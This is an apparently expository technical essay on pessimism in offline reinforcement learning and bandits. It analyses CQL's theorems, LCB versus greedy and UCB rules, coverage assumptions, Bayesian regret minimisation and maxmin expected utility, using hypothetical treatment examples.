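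Suppose four of four patients survived on treatment A and 70 of 100 survived on treatment B, with $\mu$ uniform and $\alpha = 0.05$. A makes up 4/104 of the records, so its ratio is 13 and its penalty is 0.60. B's ratio is 0.52, which raises its value by 0.02. The adjusted values are 0.40 for A and 0.72 for B, so CQL picks B.

If each treatment had 100 times as many patients and the same survival rate, all 400 patients given A would survive. A's share of the records would still be 4/104, so CQL would still lower its value to 0.40, whereas a confidence margin would shrink tenfold. Having few records doesn't increase the penalty either. If two treatments have one patient each and $\mu$ is uniform, both penalties are zero, however noisy the estimates are.

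When coverage is uneven, CQL can correct selection bias that a support constraint does not. In the bandit with a thousand actions, each bad action makes up 1/10,999 of the records. Under a uniform $\mu$, CQL lowers each bad action's estimated value by about $10\alpha$ and raises the good action's by nearly $\alpha$. Any $\alpha$ above about 0.001 therefore ranks the good action above the bad ones whose estimates are high by chance.

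### Two lower bounds

Kumar and colleagues first analyse the objective without the term that raises recorded actions. The update then subtracts $\alpha\mu/\hat\pi_\beta$ from every estimated backup. The estimated backup can itself be too high because of sampling noise, by at most

$$e(s,a) = \frac{C R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

with high probability. Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of records of the pair, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, and $C$ a constant that depends on the noise and the confidence level. Write $\mathcal S^\pi[x]$ for the expected discounted sum of a quantity $x$ along the path of policy $\pi$. Their Theorem 3.1 adds up both effects:

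$$\hat Q^\pi(s,a) \;\le\; Q^\pi(s,a) - \alpha\,\mathcal S^\pi\!\left[\frac{\mu}{\hat\pi_\beta}\right](s,a) + \mathcal S^\pi[e](s,a).$$

If $\mu$ gives every action nonzero probability, a large enough $\alpha$ makes the middle term outweigh the last one, so every Q-value in a recorded state is a lower bound on the true value.

Choosing a policy doesn't require a lower bound on every action, only one on the average value of the actions the policy takes. Theorem 3.2 gives this for the full objective with $\mu = \pi$:

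$$\hat V^\pi(s) \;\le\; V^\pi(s) - \alpha\,\mathcal S^\pi[D](s) + \mathcal S^\pi[e](s), \qquad D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

Some of the terms in $D$ can be negative, but their sum can't be, because it equals

$$D(s) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a\mid s) - \hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s))^2}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

If the doctors gave each dose to half of the patients and the policy always gives the high dose, $D = 1$. If only 4 of 104 patients received a treatment and the policy always gives it, $D = 25$. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the raising term has to use the data distribution, because with any other distribution some policy would get a negative average penalty.

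The required $\alpha$ is proportional to $1/D$, so it becomes very large for a policy close to the behaviour policy. For a policy that copies the data exactly, $D$ is zero and no $\alpha$ is large enough, because the penalty is zero but the estimate of the policy's value still contains sampling noise.

The paper's main text measures that noise by the number of records in the state, which understates it for rare actions. If a policy always takes an action that appears in only one of a state's 1,000 records, its value estimate there is as noisy as an estimate from a single record. The condition in the appendix uses the count for each state-action pair, as $e(s,a)$ does here.

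Both theorems concern a fixed policy, but during learning the policy changes along with the Q-values. By Theorem 3.3, the lower bound still holds if the policy changes slowly enough. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the policy more slowly than the Q-function in their robot experiments.

### The theorems leave out the actions that motivated them

Kumar and colleagues present CQL as a remedy for overestimated values of out-of-distribution actions, but Theorem 3.1 requires $\mu$ to put weight only on actions that occur in the data. For simplicity, the analysis also assumes that every action occurs in every recorded state. The parameter $\alpha$ offsets $e(s,a)$, the sampling noise of recorded actions. With exact backups this error is zero, and the bounds hold even at $\alpha = 0$.

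So for problems small enough to list in a table, the theorems justify CQL as a correction for noise. The correction is awkward because the noise depends on $1/\sqrt n$, while the penalty depends on each action's share of the data.

If we drop the assumption, an unsupported action contributes only $\alpha\mu(a)Q(a)$ to the single-decision objective, with no squared error to keep $Q(a)$ from falling. Lowering $Q(a)$ always reduces the objective, so the value falls without limit for any positive $\alpha$. With the soft maximum, the downward pressure weakens as the value falls but never reverses.

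Kumar and colleagues suggest clamping Q-values to the range $\pm 2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ if they might fall outside it. The value of an unsupported action then ends up at the lower limit, which is below any return the action could have. In the tabular case, CQL therefore treats unsupported actions much as a support constraint does, and the size of $\alpha$ affects only the values of actions recorded in the data.

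### What shared features add

A network cannot lower one value without changing others, so the penalty on an unsupported action need not be infinite. Theorem D.1, in the appendix to the CQL paper, covers Q-functions that are linear in a set of features. It gives a lower bound on the policy's value, averaged over recorded states, if $\alpha$ is large enough to offset the error from approximating the values with a linear function.

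In the drug example, the survival rate is assumed to be linear in the dose. Half of the patients received no drug, the other half received half the maximum dose, and the policy would give everyone the full dose. Minimising the CQL objective changes the three values as follows.

| Dose | Share of records | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $+3\alpha$ |
| Half | 50% | $-3\alpha$ |
| Full | 0% | $-9\alpha$ |

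The penalty on the untried full dose is now finite because the line must still fit the recorded doses. The half dose also loses value, even though half of the patients received it, because it lies on the same line. The linearity assumption determines the size of both changes, and adding more patients in the same proportions would not alter them.

The theorem is false for some sets of features. Its proof relies on the claim that the average penalty is never negative. Suppose the regression has no constant term, so that value is a single weight times the dose. The doctors gave the full dose to 90% of patients and half of it to 10%, and the policy always gives the half dose. Raising the values of the recorded actions then has more effect on the weight than lowering the value of the half dose, so the weight increases and CQL raises the half dose's value by $0.24\alpha$. This happens even if the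 true values are exactly linear and the backups are exact, a case in which the theorem guarantees a lower bound for any positive $\alpha$. Including a constant term fixes the problem.

Theorem D.2 extends the argument to neural networks by assuming that a network behaves like a linear function during one small training step. Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. In both cases, the required $\alpha$ also depends on the gap between the fitted and true values of the actions the policy takes, which can't be determined from the dataset for unsupported actions.

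Most of the evidence that CQL controls such actions in practice is experimental. Kumar and colleagues compared the value each method predicted for its own policy with the return that policy obtained on a simulated hopping robot. The table below includes BEAR, the 2019 method by Kumar, Tucker and colleagues that keeps the policy within the support of the data.

| Source of the data | CQL, soft maximum | CQL without the raising term | Lowest of 20 Q-networks | BEAR |
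|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert policies | −43 | −151 | +24,050 | +66 |
| Mixed policies | −11 | −23 | +2,470 | +1,399 |
| Medium policy | −7 | −157 | +885,000 | +4 |

Only the two versions of CQL underestimated every time, and the raising term made the underestimate much smaller. The paper also compares the Q-values of recorded actions with the highest Q-value among randomly drawn actions. On data from an expert, BEAR's network gave the best random action a higher Q-value than the recorded one. The gap grew during training, and BEAR's policy eventually got worse. CQL's network generally gave the recorded action the higher Q-value. These tests cover only a few datasets, but they measure the error that the tabular theorems leave out.

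### Unlimited data need not lead to the best policy

Theorem 3.5 shows that CQL learns the policy that maximises the return in the environment as estimated from the data, minus $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $D$ over the states the policy visits. The penalty measures how far the policy departs from the behaviour policy, and it doesn't shrink with more data unless someone lowers $\alpha$.

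Suppose doctors gave treatment X to 90% of patients and treatment Y to 10%, and unlimited data show survival rates of 50% and 80%. If the policy gives Y to a share $p$ of patients, the objective is

$$0.5 + 0.3p - \alpha\,\frac{(p-0.1)^2}{0.09}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$ the maximum is at $p = 0.37$. The policy saves 61% of patients when it could save 80%, although nothing about the two treatments is uncertain. It gives Y to everyone only if $\alpha$ is 0.015 or less.

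The proximal penalty that Buckman and colleagues tested on their grid has the same limitation. Its full form is

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\hat\pi_\beta)$$

in each state, where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. They show that this is an uncertainty penalty in which every action has the largest possible margin, $1/(1-\gamma)$, however many records it has. A method with this penalty has no guarantee of reaching the best policy, even with infinite data.

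At $\alpha \ge 1-\gamma$, the proximal method copies the data. Moving a share $q$ of decisions to a better action gains at most $q/(1-\gamma)$, because returns lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty for the move is $\alpha q/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is at least as large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 is enough to prevent any improvement.

Buckman and colleagues classify CQL and BCQ as proximal. CQL's penalty is quadratic near the behaviour policy, so it always allows a small move towards an action that looks better, as the example with X and Y illustrates. "Proximal" describes an exact support constraint less well, because that constraint doesn't penalise rare actions. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that batch-constrained Q-learning converges to the best policy under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. BCQ itself may still miss a good action that its generative model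 rarely proposes.

CQL offers some protection against doing worse than the behaviour policy. Copying the behaviour in the data incurs no penalty, so CQL selects a different policy only if its estimated improvement over the behaviour policy is at least as large as its penalty. Theorem 3.6 subtracts an allowance for sampling error from this estimated improvement to give a lower bound on the true improvement. The bound can be negative if there are few records.

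In their appendix, Kumar and colleagues describe a variant of CQL whose penalty, $\alpha(\mu - \hat\pi_\beta)/n(s,a)$, shrinks with more data. With $\alpha$ fixed, it shrinks faster than the sampling error, which falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. To keep the lower bound, $\alpha$ would have to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt n$. They propose growth of at least order $n$, which would stop the penalty from shrinking.

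### The experiments of 2020

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL mainly on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets for simulated robots. Some datasets came from a single policy, and others mixed data from good and bad policies. Scores are normalised so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100, and each result averages four training runs. The baselines included a policy trained to copy the recorded actions and two earlier offline methods, BEAR and BRAC. BRAC, which penalises departures from the behaviour policy, was tested in two forms.

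| Dataset | Copying the data | Best of the three earlier methods | CQL, soft maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, medium policy | 36.1 | 45.5 | 44.4 |
| Hopping robot, expert policy | 109.0 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
| Hopping robot, medium and expert | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
| Hopping robot, random and expert | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Robot hand with a pen, cloned data | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

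CQL did about as well as the best earlier method on data from a single policy. Its largest gains came on data that mixed random and expert behaviour, where copying fails because much of the recorded behaviour is poor. The mazes require a learner to join parts of different recorded routes, and the other methods scored at or near zero in the harder ones. CQL beat copying on human demonstrations of robot-hand tasks, but copying did clearly better on the cloned pen data.

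The size of some of CQL's gains is uncertain because the published table lists the same five baseline scores for two different walking-robot datasets, which suggests a copying error in at least one row. One of these rows contains a headline result, in which CQL scores 98.7 and the next best method scores 11.3.

In the Atari experiments, CQL and two other methods learned from small fractions of the experience that an online agent had collected. With 1% of it, CQL scored 14,012 in Q*bert and 61 in Breakout, while the better of the other two methods scored 384 and 11. With 10%, CQL still scored highest in three of the five games, but another method did better in Seaquest and Asterix.

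The Atari experiments used an $\alpha$ of 4 with 1% of the data, 1 with 10%, and 0.5 in a separate test on the first 20% of the agent's experience. This agrees with the theory, in which a lower bound needs a smaller $\alpha$ when there are more data. For the robots, the program adjusted $\alpha$ during training, raising it when the soft maximum exceeded the average value of recorded actions by more than a set budget and lowering it towards zero otherwise. The budget was 10 for the walking, running and hopping robots and 5 for the robot hand and a set of kitchen tasks. Adjusting $\alpha$ worked much better in the mazes than fixing it at 5, but someone still has to choose the budget.

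## Choosing a standard of success: what each one recommends

Pessimistic value iteration and CQL both have guarantees, but a guarantee is a reason to use a method only for someone who accepts the measure of success it uses. The earlier bandit with two arms, worth 0.5 and 0, shows how much the choice of measure matters. One arm again has 99 records and the other has one. The LCB rule here subtracts one standard error, $1/\sqrt n$, from each average, and the optimistic upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds the same amount. The average regrets are as follows.

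| Better arm | LCB | Greedy | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with 99 records | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| The one with a single record | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

LCB does best if the better arm has most of the records, and UCB does best if the better arm has only one record. The greedy rule has the smallest worst-case regret of the three, and also the smallest average regret if the two cases are equally likely. The argument for a penalty therefore depends on how much weight each case should get.

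### Worst-case regret barely separates the rules

Xiao and colleagues first judge rules by their *minimax* performance, meaning their regret on the least favourable problem. They fix the number of records $n_i$ for each of $k$ arms and let the true means take any values between 0 and 1. One theorem gives a floor that no rule can beat:

$$\text{worst-case regret} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{13\sqrt{n_{\min}}},$$

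where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records for the least-recorded arm. (The floor is somewhat higher if many arms have few records.) Another theorem gives a ceiling for every rule that scores arms by their average plus $\alpha/\sqrt{n_i}$, as long as $\alpha$ is between $-\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$ and $+\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$:

$$\text{worst-case regret} \;\le\; 12\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}.$$

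The failure probability $\delta$ depends only on $k$ and $n_{\min}$. Greedy, LCB and UCB all belong to this family, so they are minimax optimal up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

The proof of the floor, like the proof of Jin and colleagues' lower bound, uses two problems that produce similar data. In one problem, the arm with the fewest records is slightly better than another arm whose value is known, and in the other it is slightly worse. If the gap is one standard error, even the best rule picks the wrong arm 16% of the time, so no rule can avoid a loss of order $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$.

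To derive the upper bound, let $\beta = \sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$. With high probability, every average is within $\beta/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ of its true value. The adjustment moves each score by at most the same amount, so every score is within $2\beta/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ of the true value. The option with the highest score therefore has a true value at most $4\beta/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ below the best available. This bound holds whether $\alpha$ is positive or negative.

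"Optimal" is a weak guarantee here. With two arms and $n_{\min} = 1{,}000$, the floor is 0.0024 and the ceiling is 0.54, so two rules could both qualify even if one had 200 times the regret of the other. The choice between greed and pessimism matters most when some arm has a single record, but the ceiling is then above 1 and rules out nothing.

### No rule is best on every problem

Xiao and colleagues then derive a regret bound for each rule on each problem. LCB's bound is small if at least one good arm has many records. UCB's bound is small if, for at least one good arm, every worse arm has many records. For the greedy rule's bound to be small, both conditions must hold for the same good arm.

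Simulations tested these predictions on bandits with 100 arms, whose true means fall from 1 in steps of 0.01. Each rule ran 500 times on each of four kinds of dataset.

| How the records were spread | Lowest regret |
|---|---|
| 30% on the best arm, the rest even | LCB |
| 30% on the tenth-best arm, the rest even | LCB |
| Almost none on the best arm, the rest even | UCB |
| Almost none on any of the ten best arms, the rest even | UCB |

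Optimism does best in the last two rows because UCB adds the largest bonus to the arms with the fewest records, which are the best arms in these rows. In the third row, a rule can ignore the best arm and still lose little, since the second-best is only 0.01 worse and has ordinary coverage. In the fourth, a rule that avoids the arms with few records loses at least 0.10.

Xiao and colleagues also asked how often each kind of case arises. Suppose a random set of $m$ out of $k$ arms has unlimited data and every other arm has one record. LCB's regret bound is then lower than UCB's with probability at least

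$$1 - \binom{k}{m}^{-1}.$$

With ten arms, five of them well recorded, LCB has a lower regret bound than UCB on 99.6% of problems. Exceptions are possible only when the well-recorded arms are the five worst. Simulations of actual regret showed the same pattern. With two arms, LCB and UCB each had lower regret on half of the problems, and LCB's share rose quickly towards 100% as the number of arms grew.

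This is a real argument for pessimism, but it is based on the number of wins and ignores their size. It also relies on the assumption that the number of records is unrelated to how good an arm is. Data from competent doctors should favour LCB even more, while data from doctors who systematically avoided the best treatments would favour UCB.

Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline rule can be instance optimal, even with two arms. Instance optimality, a standard from the theory of online bandits, roughly requires a rule to match the best rule on every problem. They consider rules that favour one arm, picking it unless its average trails the other's by more than some threshold. If the thresholds are modest, all of these rules are minimax optimal up to a constant. Each does extremely well when the arm it favours is the better one. Xiao and colleagues then construct two problems with the arms'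 roles reversed and show that the greedy rule best balances performance across the two. Any rule must therefore do far worse on at least one of them than the rule biased towards the better arm.

The theorem concerns the ratio of the regrets, which can grow without limit even when both regrets are negligible. With two arms worth 1 and 0 and 100 records each, the greedy rule picks the wrong arm with probability $8\times10^{-13}$. A rule that picks the better arm unless it trails by more than 0.2 errs with probability $1\times10^{-17}$. The greedy rule's regret is about 70,000 times as large, but both are too small to matter in practice. The theorem rules out a universally best rule in this relative sense, but it doesn't imply that a sensible rule will do badly when every arm has plenty of data.

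### A weighting under which pessimism wins

To distinguish between the rules, Xiao and colleagues divide the regret on each problem by a measure of the problem's difficulty: the error an analyst would make in estimating the best arm's value if told which arm it is. This error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_b}$, where $n_b$ is the number of records for the best arm.

LCB's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln N}$ times this difficulty on every problem, where $N$ is the total number of records. This follows from the earlier bound of twice the margin at the best arm. Greedy and UCB have no such limit. If the best arm is 0.1 better than the other, which has a single record, the greedy rule's regret is at least 0.046 however many records the best arm has. The difficulty falls towards zero as the best arm's records increase, so the ratio of regret to difficulty grows without limit.

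The choice of weighting largely determines the winner. A similar chain of inequalities shows that, whenever the margins hold, UCB's regret is at most twice the margin of the arm it *chooses*:

$$v_b \;\le\; \hat v_b + w_b \;\le\; \hat v_c + w_c \;\le\; v_c + 2w_c .$$

With two arms, UCB can therefore lose at most twice the poor arm's margin. If we measured difficulty by how hard the poor arm's value is to predict, UCB would be nearly optimal, while LCB and greedy would fail whenever the good arm had the single record. Xiao and colleagues accordingly describe pessimism as useful when the data are informative about the best option's value. To decide whether a particular dataset meets this condition, we have to make a judgement about how people collected it.

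### Data that cover a good policy

In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) build that judgement into the problem definition, and they do find LCB optimal over a wide range of data. Their coverage coefficient, $C^*$, is Jiang and Xie's measure applied only to the best policy. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often that policy visits the pair to how often the pair appears in the data. In a bandit, it is one divided by the best arm's share of the records, so $C^* = 1$ means that the data contain only the best arm.

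Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, rank the usual coverage assumptions by strength. They consider coverage of one optimal policy arguably the weakest assumption that still lets a learner find the optimal value accurately. This assumption is hard to verify because computing $C^*$ requires knowing the best policy. If nobody tried the best treatment, $C^*$ is infinite, but this can't be detected from the records.

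The greedy rule can fail even when $C^*$ is close to 1. In the bandit with a thousand actions, $C^*$ is only 1.1, yet the greedy rule nearly always picks a bad action. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size of 500 or more there is a bandit with $C^* \le 1.1$ on which the greedy rule's expected regret is nearly 0.3. LCB's regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\ln(2N|\mathcal A|)}{N}},$$

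where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of arms. For $C^* \ge 2$, no method can improve on the order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ in the worst case, so LCB is optimal there apart from the logarithm.

This is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' finding that the rules tie, because the two papers take the worst case over different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues fix the counts and let any arm be the best, including one with a single record. Rashidinejad and colleagues allow only problems in which the best arm accounts for at least $1/C^*$ of the data on average. In the two-arm example, this removes the second row of the table, where LCB did badly. In the remaining problems, the scarce arms are all inferior, and the main danger is that the greedy rule will choose one of them because of one lucky record.

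### When the data come from near-experts

If the best arm supplies more than half of the records ($C^* < 2$), a bandit learner can do better than LCB by ignoring the rewards and choosing the arm with the most records. The regret of this rule is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-N\Big[\ln\tfrac{C^*}{2} + \tfrac12\ln\tfrac{1}{C^*-1}\Big]\Big).$$

At $C^* = 1.5$, when the best arm has two thirds of the records, the bound for choosing the most-recorded arm is 0.003 for 100 records and below 0.00001 for 200. LCB's bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$. But the most-recorded arm can be a bad one once $C^*$ exceeds 2.

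LCB turns into the most-recorded rule as its penalty grows and into the greedy rule as the penalty shrinks. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting achieves the best possible rate at both $C^* = 1.5$ and $C^* = 6$, so someone who doesn't know whether the doctors were usually right can't choose a penalty that is ideal in both situations.

The result changes when there are at least two states and still only one decision to make in each, as when a hospital treats several types of patient. For $S$ states, LCB's regret is at most of order

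$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N},$$

ignoring logarithms, and no method can beat this in the worst case at any value of $C^*$. The $S/N$ term covers rare states in which the best action never appears in the data. When $C^*$ is very close to 1, the square root nearly vanishes and the regret falls as $1/N$, which is as fast as copying a true expert. LCB achieves this without being told how good the data are. Where experts take the best action far more often than all the others together, the other actions have much larger penalties, and LCB picks the expert's choice almost regardless of the recorded rewards.

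Copying the most common action no longer works in this setting. At $C^* = 1.1$, the doctors' most frequent choice can be wrong for a tenth of all patients, so copying it can lose at least 0.1 even with unlimited data. LCB corrects such mistakes as data accumulates because its penalties shrink.

"Eventually" can take a long time. For this theorem, Rashidinejad and colleagues set the penalty at

$$\sqrt{\frac{2000\,\ln(2S|\mathcal A|N)}{n(s,a)}}.$$

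With ten states, two actions and 10,000 records, an action recorded 900 times in some state has a penalty of 5.4, and one recorded 100 times has a penalty of 16. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, too narrow a range to offset this difference, so the rule picks the action recorded more often. The printed algorithm also gives an action with no records a penalty of 1, which at this sample size would rank it above both. The theorem describes how regret falls as data accumulate, but its constants are unsuitable for practical use.

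For tasks with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues combine LCB with value iteration. Their regret bound is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{SC^*}{(1-\gamma)^5N}},$$

and it improves to order $S/((1-\gamma)^4N)$ when $C^*$ is within about $1/N$ of 1. Compared with what they prove unavoidable, the general bound asks for $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as much data, which is a factor of 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. For data between near-expert quality and a constant distance from it, they could only conjecture in 2021 that LCB is optimal, and they supported the conjecture with a worked example lasting three steps. The obstacle is that the estimated value of the next state enters every comparison, so a large difference in penalties no longer guarantees that LCB picks the expert's action.

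### Bayesian standards: average value, assured value and regret

The results so far concern repeated draws of the dataset with the true values fixed, whereas a Bayesian analysis keeps the observed dataset fixed and treats the true values as uncertain. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2024) shows that a Bayesian analysis can still have several possible goals, which call for different choices.

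Suppose an established treatment has a known survival rate of 60%, and the posterior for a new treatment's survival rate is normal, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Standard | Established | New | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average survival rate | 60% | 70% | New |
| Survival rate exceeded with 90% probability | 60% | 57% | Established |
| Regret not exceeded with 90% probability | 23 points | 3 points | New |

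By the first row's standard, the best choice is the treatment with the highest posterior mean, as the earlier theorem showed. This choice also minimises average regret, because the value of the truly best treatment doesn't depend on which one the hospital picks. The second row's standard suits someone who wants a result they can count on. With a normal posterior, subtracting 1.28 standard deviations from the mean gives exactly the quantity in that row, so an LCB rule is the right method if the choice must be a single treatment.

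The third row is the standard that Petrik and colleagues study. For a policy $\pi$ and a tolerance $\delta$, their *high-confidence Bayesian regret* is the smallest $\epsilon$ for which

$$P\Big(\max_a v_a - v_\pi \le \epsilon \;\Big|\; \text{data}\Big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The established treatment does badly because the new one may turn out to be far better. A penalty counts uncertainty only as a possible loss, whereas under this standard the potential of a rejected option is a possible loss too. (All three rows treat the decision as final; a hospital that could switch after early results would have more reason to try the new treatment.)

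Petrik and colleagues generalise the example to one sure action worth zero and $k-1$ independent uncertain ones. Each uncertain action has a posterior standard deviation of 1 and a posterior mean equal to LCB's penalty multiplier $\beta$. Every action then has a lower bound of zero, and LCB is assumed to choose the sure one. For $k = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, LCB's regret is therefore $2.27 + \beta$, or 3.9 with the common multiplier of 1.64, while any one of the uncertain actions has a regret of about 2.9.

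Their conclusion that LCB is inherently unsuited to minimising Bayesian regret goes a little too far. At $\beta = 0.5$ the sure action's regret is 2.8, slightly below that of the greedy choice, so a small penalty does no harm here. Their paper also gives a threshold for $\beta$ above which LCB must do worse than greedy, but an algebraic slip in the printed formula puts this threshold near 1 for large $k$. Their own bounds imply a threshold between 2.2 and 2.8 for anything from 2 to 1,000 actions. FlatOPO, the published LCB method they mainly criticise, still exceeds this easily. Its multiplier is $\sqrt{5d\ln(1/\delta)}$ for a problem with $d$ parameters, or 7.6 posterior standard deviations at $d = 5$ and 24 at $d = 50$.

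Their alternative, BRMOB, minimises an upper bound on the regret directly. Let $m_a(\pi)$ and $s_a(\pi)$ be the posterior mean and standard deviation of the amount by which action $a$ beats policy $\pi$. BRMOB's basic version looks for the policy that minimises

$$\max_a\big[m_a(\pi) + \nu\, s_a(\pi)\big].$$

A union bound over the actions shows that the multiplier $\nu$ is at most $\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$, and a region that contains the true parameters with probability $1-\delta$ gives a bound of $\sqrt{5d\ln(1/\delta)}$. The formula adds the uncertainty of a comparison to the regret, so a policy is penalized for neglecting an uncertain action.

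BRMOB may also choose at random between actions. Suppose two treatments have equal posterior means and the difference between their true survival rates has a standard deviation of 10 points. Giving everyone the same treatment has a 90% regret of 12.8 points. Giving each to a random half of the patients reduces this to 8.2 points, because half the patients then get the better treatment, whichever it is. Randomising doesn't change average survival, so it doesn't help a hospital that cares only about the average.

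Petrik and colleagues compared BRMOB with FlatOPO, the greedy choice by posterior mean, and a method that searches over 4,000 samples from the posterior. They used simulated bandits with 5 or 50 independent actions, and others with 10 to 100 actions that share four features. Averaged over 100 runs at $\delta = 0.1$, BRMOB generally had the lowest regret, and its advantage was greatest when data were scarce. BRMOB had more difficulty when there were far more actions than features. The greedy choice clearly beat FlatOPO, and the researchers found no value of $\beta$ for which the LCB rule beat the greedy choice.

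These experiments favour Bayesian methods because the simulated values come from the same prior that the methods assume, and the regret calculation uses the same posterior. They do not test what happens when the prior is wrong about actions with little data. For example, a prior that overestimates the value of the ward's untried dose would also make rejecting that dose appear to increase regret.

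### Caution as a preference

So far, a penalty has had to earn its place by reducing some measured loss. Decision theorists also have a defence of caution that makes no such claim. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, published in 1989, start from conditions on a person's preferences between *acts*, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If the preferences satisfy all the conditions, the person chooses as if maximising

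$$\min_{p\in\mathcal C}\;\mathbb E_p[u(f)],$$

where $f$ is the act, $u$ measures how good each outcome is, and $\mathcal C$ is a set of probability distributions over the states. The person acts as though the least favourable distribution in $\mathcal C$ were true.

Several of the conditions are standard ones, namely that the person can compare any two acts, that the comparisons are transitive and continuous, and that an act that is better in every state is better overall. Two others are distinctive. *Uncertainty aversion* means that someone who is indifferent between two acts likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one. *Certainty-independence* means that the person's preference between two acts doesn't change when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with an outcome that is the same in every state.

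Suppose a disease has two variants. Treatment A saves 80% of patients with variant 1 and 40% with variant 2, and treatment B does the reverse. If $\mathcal C$ contains every probability of variant 1 from 30% to 70%, each treatment saves 52% of patients in its own worst case. Choosing between them by coin toss saves 60% on average under either variant, so a maxmin chooser strictly prefers the toss. Someone who maximises expected value under a single distribution might be indifferent to the toss but would never strictly prefer it to both treatments.

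The preferences in this example also violate the independence axiom of ordinary expected-utility theory, which Gilboa and Schmeidler give up. Under that axiom, mixing two acts with any third act in the same proportion doesn't change which one a person prefers. Here the person is indifferent between A and B, but prefers an equal mix of A and B, which is the coin toss, to an equal mix of B with itself, which is just B. Certainty-independence permits this because it applies only to mixing with sure outcomes, and B is not a sure outcome and can act as a hedge.

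If $\mathcal C$ allows each option's value to be anywhere within its confidence margin, the worst value of every option is its lower bound, and the maxmin rule becomes the LCB rule. A hospital with maxmin preferences makes no mistake when it keeps the established treatment at 60% and rejects one that is probably better, because it knowingly accepts lower average survival to protect against the worst case. The rule protects against low value but not against high regret. If the new treatment's survival rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the established one has a higher worst-case value (60% against 50%) but also a higher worst-case regret (30 percentage points against 10).

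The axioms give little help in deciding how pessimistic to be. Unless a person is indifferent between all acts, their preferences determine $\mathcal C$ uniquely, but the axioms don't connect that set to a confidence level or to the number of records. They also don't require any strict caution. A set $\mathcal C$ with only one distribution satisfies every axiom, and a person with that set maximises expected value.

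## Setting the size of the penalty: a worked comparison

The usual rules give definite amounts to subtract, unlike Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, and these amounts differ widely even on a tiny dataset. Suppose option A has 100 records that average 0.50, and option B has four that average 0.90. Each record has normal noise with a standard deviation of one.

### Three rules on the same records

Under a standard normal prior, the posterior mean multiplies A's average by 100/101 and B's by 4/5. B still has the higher posterior mean, 0.72 to A's 0.495, and is the better option with probability 0.69. The average regret is 0.09 for choosing B and 0.32 for choosing A.

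At 95% confidence, the LCB rule sets each option's margin so that its average has at most a 2.5% chance of exceeding the true value by more than that margin. For normal noise, a margin of $\sqrt{2\ln 40} = 2.72$ standard errors is enough. The rule therefore subtracts 0.27 from A's average and 1.36 from B's.

For CQL, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the penalised distribution is uniform. A, with 96% of the records, gains 0.024, while B, with 4%, loses 0.60. The right half of the table keeps the same averages but has 1,000 times as many records.

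| Rule | A (100) | B (4) | Choice | A (100,000) | B (4,000) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.90 | B | 0.50 | 0.90 | B |
| Posterior mean | 0.495 | 0.72 | B | 0.50 | 0.90 | B |
| LCB | 0.23 | −0.46 | A | 0.49 | 0.86 | B |
| CQL | 0.524 | 0.30 | A | 0.524 | 0.30 | A |

On the small dataset, B's average is 0.4 higher than A's, but its standard error is also 0.4 higher (0.5 against 0.1). LCB therefore picks A whenever the multiplier on the standard error is above 1, which includes 1.96, the multiplier for an exact normal margin. CQL picks A at any $\alpha$ above 0.032.

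On the large dataset, B leads by about 25 standard errors. LCB would already have switched to B at 7.4 times the original data. CQL still picks A and loses 0.4, because B's share of the records hasn't changed. Lowering $\alpha$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ would bring it to 0.0016, and CQL would then pick B. Buckman and colleagues object that such a schedule is principled only if it follows an estimate of the uncertainty, and anyone who has that estimate might as well subtract it directly.

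### An option that nobody has tried

An option C with no records would have a posterior mean equal to its prior mean, here zero, so B would still win. If all three options shared a prior mean above 0.90, C would win, because shrinkage can pull B's estimate up towards the prior mean but never past it.

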